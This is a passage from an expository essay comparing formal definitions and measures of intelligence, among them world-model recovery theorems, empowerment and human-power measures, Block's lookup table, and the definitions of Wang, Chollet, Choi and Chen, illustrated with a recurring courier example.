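None of the four couriers meets this standard, because each one ignores the address on the parcel. The flexible courier never delivers to the station, so its δ is 1. Success at the depot can't make up for that failure here, although it could in Goertzel's average over a distribution of goals.

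### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose road A is open on 75 per cent of attempts, independently each time, and the dispatcher doesn't know this figure. The dispatcher offers a courier two ways to succeed:

- hand in a red form, then try road A 20 times and get through at most *k* times
- hand in a blue form, then try road A 20 times and get through more than *k* times

The courier can't influence how often the road is open, so the only useful decision is which form to hand in. The number of times the road is open in 20 attempts follows the binomial distribution. The chance of getting through at most *k* times is 0.38 for *k* = 14, which makes blue the best choice, and 0.59 for *k* = 15, which makes red the best choice. The dispatcher raises *k* from zero, sees the courier switch at 15, and estimates the probability that the road is open as 15/20 = 0.75.

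A less reliable courier gives a less exact estimate. If δ is 0.5, the switch can come at 14, 15 or 16, and the estimate lies between 0.70 and 0.80.

Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a full table of transition probabilities, which Richens and colleagues call a world model. Other writers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the term's meanings, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

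### The error bound

If *p* is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with twenty attempts has depth 41, one for the form and two for each attempt. At that depth, the error bound for road A is 0.097 for a perfect courier and 0.137 for one with δ = 0.5. Halving the bound requires goals about four times as deep. An agent that achieves 1 per cent of the best possible success rate needs goals about a hundred times as deep to match a perfect agent's bound.

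The bound is loose for rare events. If a bridge fails on one crossing in 1,000, goals of depth 41 allow an error of 0.007, seven times the failure probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned that the bridge ever fails.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption but requires δ to be below one half. This limit is needed because a courier who picks the form by tossing a fair coin always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even though the courier's choices reveal nothing about the road.

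Cifuentes also simplifies the questions by letting the dispatcher ask the courier to choose between finding the road open *r* times in a row and finding it closed *s* times in a row. This goal combines only two sequences, whereas the original covers every possible order of open and closed, more than a million for 20 attempts. For agents that don't randomise, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to log *n* / *n* instead of 1/√*n*.

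Cifuentes also proves that the result holds even if the agent can't tell one state from another. After handing in the right form, the courier can wander at random, because the goals have no deadline and in a finite, connected town it will keep coming back to road A. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for time might make the theorem false. The theorem can also fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, the agent can do as well as possible on such goals without knowing any transition probabilities.

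The questions in the proof test whether the agent knows the odds, and an agent could answer them all correctly with no skill at finding another route around a barrier. The full definition covers many other goals, so it does require that skill where it affects success, but the proof doesn't use this requirement.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these runs.

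| Depth setting of the questions | 500 training steps | 3,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions hardly help with the least trained agents, because those agents have an inaccurate picture of the environment. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that did well on average.

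The result is encouraging, but the agents already had explicit world models and chose their actions by planning with them. The experiment shows that the questions can recover an existing model. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a world model acquires one through training.

### How much the conditions demand

The theorem does not cover every system that often succeeds. A courier who delivers perfectly to 99 addresses but never to the hundredth has a δ of 1, however good the courier's average. The experiment suggests that a good average may be enough, but nobody has proved this in general. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other, which excludes environments where a mistake can be permanent, such as a town where a courier can die in an accident.

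Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Block's huge look-up table would also encode a model if it gave a good enough action for every goal and history. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly points out that an earlier theorem on causal models doesn't establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

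The dispatcher can recover a model only because the dispatcher chose the goals. *Math for AI safety* notes that without further assumptions, behaviour alone is not enough to recover both a goal and a model, because many goal-model pairs fit the same behaviour, as with the misdirected courier.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments also requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, because the agent must know which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Suppose a warning lamp and a barrier on road A always change at the same moment. A courier can reach every goal in town without knowing which one controls the other. The courier needs that knowledge only when someone breaks the lamp.

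### One-step goals and single rewards

An agent doesn't need to know any transition probabilities to be perfect at every goal it must meet in the next step. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. If a courier chooses road A over road B, the dispatcher learns that A is at least as good a choice, but A's chance of being open could still be anything from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can narrow this range for any transition. Their proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Goals with more steps avoid this problem because they let the dispatcher compare repeated events, and the point at which the courier switches gives an estimate of the probability.

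An agent with one fixed goal still reveals something. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much. Mutual information is the average number of bits that learning one thing provides about another. They consider an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, rewards that depend on the state, and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. An observer who learns which policy is optimal gains exactly

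n log₂ m bits

about the environment. In a town with 16 places and four exits from each, that is 16 × 2 = 32 bits.

The proof relies on symmetry. Relabelling the exits turns a town where one policy is best into a town where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of all possible towns. There are 4¹⁶, or 2³², possible policies, so learning which one is best leaves only one in 2³² of the possible towns and gives 32 bits of information.

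This requires the observer to start with a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities, or with some other prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled. Most people know more than that about a town, for example that the north exit leads north. An observer who already knows the best exit from eight of the places, and nothing about the other eight, gains only 16 bits. Harwood and colleagues show that no prior gives more than *n* log₂ *m*.

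Thirty-two bits is also very little compared with the whole environment, which has 16 × 4 × 15 = 960 independent transition probabilities. It is exactly enough to write the policy down as a list of exits. A courier could follow a list written by someone else without having learned anything about the town. The observer gains the information only by knowing both the reward and that the list is optimal for it. Harwood and colleagues leave good but suboptimal policies to future work.

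Their result even covers a reward collected over a single step, if the agent might start in any state. This doesn't contradict the result about one-step goals, because seeing a courier prefer road A makes some towns more probable than others but doesn't rule out any particular value for road A.

### Power as the ability to attain goals

Success across many goals can also serve as a measure of power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want a robot to increase people's power without knowing what they want. They therefore ask how well a person could attain each of many possible goals if that person were pursuing it. The capability C(s, g) for goal *g* from state *s* is

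- 1 if *s* is in the target set for *g*
- 0 if the process has ended anywhere else
- otherwise γ times the expected capability in the next state

where γ is a discount for delay. A person's individual power combines these capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over the possible goals. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms is that reliable attainment is better than uncertain attainment, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. With ζ = 2 and no discount, a courier who always reaches 8 of the 16 addresses and never the others scores 3 bits. One who reaches all 16 half the time scores 2 bits. A plain average can't separate these two couriers, and this measure favours the narrow but reliable one.

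With the same settings, a courier who can deliver anywhere scores 4 bits. The flexible and misdirected couriers both score 0, because each always reaches one address and never any other. The fixed-route courier reaches the depot with probability 0.75 and a single wrong address with probability 0.25, so it scores log₂(0.75² + 0.25²) ≈ −0.68. The wandering courier scores −4. The misdirected courier isn't penalized for having the wrong address, because the station is a goal someone might have.

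Individual power is still not a measure of intelligence, because having cash to pay the road crew would raise an agent's power, as it should, without making the agent more skilled.

### Empowerment

An older measure of power leaves out goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future states. When the effects of actions are fully predictable, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures the agent can bring about. A courier who can end up at any of 16 places has an empowerment of 4 bits, if only the final place counts.

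Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two measures through a third, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the path that follows. They prove that

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

where B is a lower limit that rises with individual power. The reason for the lower limit is that if people usually attain their goals, an observer can usually guess the goal from the result. For a courier who reaches each of 16 equally likely addresses three times out of four, B is 2.21 bits out of a possible 4.

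A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to attain any of their goals. In one of the paper's examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps. A robot can either block all the goals and leave seven useless switches working, or freeze the switches and make every goal attainable. The person's empowerment is 9 bits in the first case and 3.70 bits in the second, so a robot that maximised empowerment would block the goals.

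High revelation doesn't guarantee success either. If a sorting office sends every depot parcel to the station and every station parcel to the depot, an observer can work out where each parcel was meant to go, but none gets there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a two-goal case in which a working system and a swapped one both reveal 0.9 bits, but people attain their goals 90 per cent of the time with the first and never with the second.

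Even without such traps, the measures often give different best states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment and revelation gave the same best state in 57.8 per cent of the environments, and revelation and B did in 41.8 per cent.

### When a detour counts as failure

The proof of the lower limit B requires that no path satisfy more than one goal, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first target a path enters. An attempt to reach one target fails if the path enters another first.

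Suppose that when road A is closed, the flexible courier's detour passes through the station, which is also a possible address. The courier still delivers every parcel to the depot, but on a quarter of days it enters the station first. Its capability for the depot falls from 1 to 0.75, the same as the fixed-route courier's, so the score no longer reflects the one difference between them that James cared about.

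Heitzig and Potham's own rule doesn't have this effect, because it checks each goal separately. Passing through the station doesn't reduce a courier's capability unless the process ends there, though discounting reduces it for longer routes. If γ is 0.99 per move and the flexible courier needs 6 moves with road A open and 14 with it closed, its capability is 0.92 and the fixed-route courier's is 0.71.

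Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the first-target rule a device for analysis, not a claim that people care about the order of outcomes. They also prove a lower limit on revelation for goals that overlap, based on how often people attain the goal they pursue compared with how often a path would satisfy a goal picked at random. Suppose a courier always reaches the right one of 16 addresses but passes through one other address on a quarter of trips. The first-target rule guarantees 2.21 bits of revelation, while the limit for overlapping goals guarantees 3.68.

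A definition of intelligence as reaching goals by many paths should count a detour as success unless the goal forbids it. For example, a goal might be to deliver a parcel without taking it through the station. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow for this by defining a goal as a set of acceptable paths, so a dispatcher can forbid the station for one parcel and permit it for the rest.

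## Whether reaching goals is what intelligence consists in

Nearly every measure so far starts from a goal, whether an observer sets it, infers it from behaviour or averages over many goals. Some critics reply that a system could reach its goals without intelligence. Others think intelligence operates before there is a goal.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. Whenever a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far, and prints its next line. Judges can't distinguish the machine from a person, but it only looks up replies. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. He concluded that good results alone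 don't make behaviour intelligent, because its intelligence depends partly on how the system produces it.

A courier could do the same with the morning's list of road closures and a book that gives a route to the depot for each road layout. In the couriers' town, a four-page book is enough for a perfect success rate.

Many people reply that Block's machine is too big to exist. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, estimates the size of a table for conversations of 100 words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings, and each reply takes about 1,300 bits, so the table needs about 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Choi's count includes nonsense, which Block's list leaves out, but an hour's conversation runs to thousands of words, so the list would still be far too long. The courier's book has the same problem. In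 a town with 30 roads, any of which may be closed, it needs more than a billion (2³⁰) pages, while the flexible courier's rule of trying the next road stays the same length however many roads there are.

This reply shows that any real machine that converses so well is doing something other than looking up whole conversations. It doesn't refute Block, because his claim was about what intelligence is, not what engineers can build. If the imaginary table reaches its goals without intelligence, reaching goals is only evidence of intelligence, however good that evidence is in practice.

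Another reply is to lower the table's score for the resources it uses, but this works only if the measure counts the stored bits or the work of writing them. Finding one entry in a sorted list of 10⁴⁰⁰ takes about 1,330 comparisons, so the table would score as very efficient on a measure that counts only the steps needed for each answer.

Choi also argues that the table must fail on new cases. There are infinitely many multiplication problems, so a finite rulebook that can answer them all has to calculate. But a judge can ask only finitely many questions in an hour, and Block's list covers all of them, so the table would fail only if the test ran past the hour.

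Legg and Hutter accept that a table with a high enough score is intelligent. Defenders of goal attainment have a better reply, which keeps Block's intuition that the table is not intelligent. The programmers had to work out a good answer to each of those remarks, so the system that achieved the goal is the programmers and the table together. The table alone does badly when given a goal the programmers didn't foresee, and an observer can establish this without looking inside it. The reply doesn't cover a table that arose by pure chance, but it is doubtful that anyone's intuitions about such an improbable accident are reliable.

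### Wang's objection to finished skills

Block's table also never learns anything. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", so the table's inability to learn would be reason enough for him to deny it intelligence.

Insufficiency here means three things. The system is finite, so its speed and memory are roughly constant. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late solution is less useful. It is open, meaning that nobody has restricted what it may be told or asked to do, and new evidence may contradict its beliefs. Under these conditions no system can guarantee the best answer. It can only use its past experience to predict the future and allocate its limited resources accordingly.

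Wang counts an attempt to adjust as adaptation whether or not it succeeds. If the future turns out to be unlike the past, an adjustment may make things worse, but it was still adaptive if the system's experience supported it. Wang therefore takes the opposite of intelligence to be "having a constant and invariant ability" rather than failure, and identifies this ability with instinct in animals and computation in machines. On this view, a sorting program has no intelligence, even though it solves its problem perfectly. Wang accepts that a fixed skill is simpler and more efficient than intelligence where little changes, and that neither works where everything changes unpredictably.

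The flexible courier has a fixed skill in this sense, because it walks up to the barrier on road A every morning, even after the crew has kept the road closed for a month. It takes different paths, as James required, but always follows the same policy, so Wang would classify it with the sorting program. A courier that starts with road B after a week of barriers is adapting, even on the morning when A reopens and B closes.

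Defenders can answer that a wide enough range of environments already rewards learning, since any fixed route fails in many of them. They can also question what counts as a constant ability, since that depends on the level of description. In NARS, Wang's own reasoning program, experience shapes the beliefs and skills, but the rules of inference and control are mostly built in. Similarly, "learn from what happens" is a single fixed policy, though the behavior it produces changes.

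It is also hard to build a scale of intelligence from attempts alone. Wang says that one system is more intelligent than another if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganise it in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently, but he gives no formula. To judge which of two couriers adapts more efficiently, we have to compare how soon their deliveries improve, which means measuring how well they reach their goals.

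Wang's objection about resources is stronger. Legg and Hutter refuse to count them, but every intelligence test that Wang knows of has a time limit, and people don't usually admire someone who solves a problem by trying every possibility, which is roughly what AIXI does. This is a good objection to Legg and Hutter's formula, but not to defining intelligence by goals, since a measure can count both the goals an agent reaches and the resources it uses to reach them.

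### Chollet's efficiency in acquiring skills

The AI researcher François Chollet turned a similar idea into a formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a task by building in more knowledge or supplying more training data, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. In condensed notation,

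intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × G ÷ (K + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill required on a task, and w is how much the observer values reaching it. C is a curriculum, meaning a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The other three terms are shares of the shortest program that solves the task:

- G, the difficulty of generalising, is the share that the shortest program for doing as well as possible in training would leave out.
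- K is the share that the system already had at the start.
- E is the share that it received from experience.

Suppose a local courier and a newcomer follow the same curriculum and both end up delivering every parcel. Let w and θ be 1 and G be 0.5. If the local started with 60 per cent of the solution and got 20 per cent from experience, the score is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.63. If the newcomer started with 20 per cent and also got 20 per cent from experience, the score is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25. A courier who started with the whole solution and learned nothing would score 0.5, which is lower than both but still above zero.

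Like universal intelligence, Chollet's formula is uncomputable and depends on a reference machine. Someone also has to choose the tasks. Chen (2026) notes in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that Chollet wants to measure AI systems specifically against human intelligence.

Chen objects that children learn some things faster than adults, so intelligence would decline with age. Dividing by prior knowledge makes the problem worse, because adults start with more of it. Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. One student may learn quickly up to 90 per cent and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes faster. In Chollet's formula, changing the required level θ can change which student counts as more intelligent.

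Defenders of goal attainment hold that Chollet's measure still scores success at tasks but changes what that success is divided by. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learners, but it doesn't penalise an agent for prior knowledge. Which measure is better depends on the use. A dispatcher who wants parcels delivered in this town has no reason to penalise the local courier's knowledge, but one sending a courier to an unfamiliar town should prefer Chollet's score.

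### Goals that form during the process

Wang and Chollet still assume a system with tasks to perform. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that this assumption leaves out the intelligence needed to identify a problem before anyone can solve it. Defining one universal goal that covers all the others would not help, since whatever serves one part of it would work against another.

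Weinbaum and Veitas borrow the idea of individuation, the process by which a distinct individual comes into being, from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. They begin with a population of elements that affect one another, without assuming any agents. By chance, some elements affect each other more often than they affect the rest. If each interaction makes similar ones more likely, the group gradually acquires a boundary. An agent with an environment around it exists only once that boundary has formed. Values can form in the same way. For example, buyers and sellers first agree on very different prices in different parts of a market, but the differences shrink as information spreads. Weinbaum and Veitas consider natural evolution the most significant example of such a process, and call it intelligent.

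For a group P of interacting elements, they propose a measure of the form

Int(P) = F(I(P), OC(P))

I(P) measures how strongly the elements' states depend on one another, and OC(P), the operational complexity, measures how many different states the whole group can be in. Both matter, because elements whose states are independent don't form a system, and elements that all do the same thing have little variety. Weinbaum and Veitas don't specify the function F.

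An example with four couriers and no dispatcher shows why that omission matters. Each courier is equally likely to be at any of 16 places. In a simple version of the two quantities, OC is the entropy of the whole group, and I is the sum of the couriers' separate entropies minus OC.

| How the four couriers move | I, bits | OC, bits | F = I × OC | F = I² × OC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
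| In two pairs | 8 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| All together | 12 | 4 | 48 | 576 |

One choice of F ranks the pairs first, and the other ranks the single group first. Neither version includes a standard for success, so couriers who coordinate perfectly to lose every parcel could get the top score.

Weinbaum and Veitas, like Wang, object that an agent in Legg and Hutter's definition can't change its environment. This is not a strong objection, because the environment's responses can depend on everything the agent has done. The environment's program can include walls that the agent knocks down and other agents that learn, as long as a computer could simulate them. It is harder to answer the objection that someone has to decide in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins. Orseau and Ring met the same difficulty when they put the agent inside its environment.

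Goals that form along the way are less of a problem, because an observer can start scoring the agent once they exist. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves describe organisms as highly optimised solutions to problems that become apparent only when we watch the organisms in their environments. Calling something a solution means comparing it with a goal, even if an observer supplies the goal afterwards. They present open-ended intelligence as a complement to the usual definition, and it makes more sense as an account of where agents and their goals come from than as a rival measure.

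### Counting outputs instead of goals

Choi's formula leaves goals out but still gives a number. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log₂ N(S) ÷ C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C(S) is the length in bits of everything needed to specify the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one barely helps to describe the other.

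A table of 100 single-digit products takes about 700 bits and has a density of log₂ 100 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.01. Long multiplication takes about 800 bits and works for numbers of any length. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so its density is roughly 6.6*n* ÷ 800, which is 0.08 for ten digits and 8.3 for a thousand. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its density grows without limit as the problems get larger. Long multiplication passes this test, but Block's table fails, with a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for 100-word conversations.

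The density is a poor scale for comparing systems that pass Choi's test. Choi puts the human brain at about 10¹⁴ bits, so a person who multiplies thousand-digit numbers on paper has a far lower density than the multiplication method alone. Choi accepts this as a consequence of the person's broader abilities and relies on whether the density keeps growing, which gives a yes-or-no answer.

The measure also works poorly for the behaviour that interested James, reaching a fixed end by varying means. If the observer counts where a courier ends up as the output, rather than the route, the flexible courier has only one output, the depot, so its density is zero. Choi gives a river a density of about zero for the same reason, since its water flows downhill whatever the slope.

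Choi answers the objection that intelligence requires goals by writing that the density measures the capacity behind goal achievement "without requiring goals to be specified". The definition doesn't refer to correctness either, so a system that generalises widely but gets everything wrong counts as badly calibrated rather than unintelligent.

On those terms, multiplying has no advantage over copying. A 50-bit program that repeats the two numbers it is given has as many independent outputs as long multiplication and 16 times the density. Choi doesn't discuss this program, but concedes that a truly random source technically passes the test. Choi excludes such a source by saying that correctness shows whether a system's capacity is directed at a subject. Elsewhere, Choi says that a system that knows a subject must be able to recognise "whether the goal has been reached", so that it can stop.

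Judging whether outputs are correct reintroduces a goal. A rule for correctness gives each input a set of target outputs, and whoever chooses the subject supplies the rule, so it works as an intended goal. If Choi replied that the copying program knows how to copy, then every short program would know how to do whatever it does, just as the wandering courier could be said to have always wanted to go where it ended up.

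The density therefore measures something needed to reach goals and doesn't replace goals in a definition of intelligence. A system with few possible outputs can't reach many different goals, but, as with empowerment, one with many outputs may still reach none. Choi calls the density complementary to Legg and Hutter's measure. The density concerns what one fixed mechanism can do, while their measure concerns the capacity to supply a suitable mechanism for each environment.

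### Comparing the candidates by stated criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar dispute over the meaning of probability. In 1950 he proposed that a scientific definition should be similar to the ordinary concept, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. Wang applied these four criteria to intelligence, and Chen uses them to compare six existing definitions with a new one.

| Definition of intelligence | Chen's main point in favour | Chen's main objection |
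|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Easy to test and useful in psychology | Leaves out infants and animals |
| Solving complex problems | Simple and close to how researchers test AI | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
| Maximising reward | Simple | People's and machines' rewards aren't comparable |
| Adapting to environments | Simple and widely accepted | Includes bacteria and neglects planning |
| Learning efficiency | Testable | Children would outrank adults |
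| Predicting | Testable and simple | A forecast doesn't lead to action |
| Predicting and benefiting | Close to everyday usage | Less simple |

Chen places both Legg and Hutter's definition and Wang's among those that define intelligence as adapting to environments. In a survey of experts that Chen cites, 56 per cent agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of the nine definitions.

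Chen prefers the last definition, "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves oil presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out. Their predictions were equally good, but Chen counts the second person as more intelligent. The benefit also has to come from the prediction, so profiting from presses reserved on a whim would not count as intelligence.

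Chen admits that this definition is less simple than those based only on prediction, reward or adaptation, but accepts this because Carnap ranked simplicity below the other criteria. Someone who gave all four criteria equal weight could reasonably prefer one of the simpler definitions. Someone who cared most about exactness would probably choose Legg and Hutter's, which includes a formula. Chen's has no formula and lets the benefit depend on the subject's own beliefs and values. Chen claims an advantage in exactness because a machine built on this definition would predict and benefit more as people do, but that argument is closer to one for similarity. Wang uses the same four criteria, says that researchers weight them subjectively, and chooses a different definition.

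Some of Chen's marks are disputable however they are weighted. Chen rates learning efficiency as less simple because it supposedly assumes unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet's formula gives a lower score to a system that needs more experience. Chen also argues that defining intelligence by external rewards favours greedy agents, such as a child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for more. Legg and Hutter add up reward over the whole interaction, so the child who waits scores higher on their measure. Including bacteria, like including the marble in the bowl, is a defect only if the definition is meant as a yes-or-no test.

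Defenders of goal attainment can also argue that part of Chen's definition supports them, because benefiting means reaching a state that the subject values. But the definition also requires the benefit to come from a prediction, which again raises Block's question about what happens inside the subject. They can reply that many trials would distinguish foresight from luck, since a person who reserves presses on a whim will lose money in most years.

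The word "intelligence" may cover more than one concept, as Carnap concluded that "probability" does. He held that people were using "probability" for both degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, similarly finds that definitions of intelligence describe different things. Some concern immediate intelligence, which is rational behaviour here and now. Others concern cumulative intelligence, which adds lifelong learning, or a full spectrum that also includes language, feelings, purposefulness and social life. Rosenbloom tentatively suggests adaptivity as their common core, based on existing definitions and personal judgement.

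If Rosenbloom is right, James and Wang can both be right about the flexible courier, which acts rationally on each trip but never learns from the previous one. Goals would still be necessary for both kinds of intelligence, since acting rationally means choosing well for some goal, and learning counts as improvement only if later choices serve a goal better.
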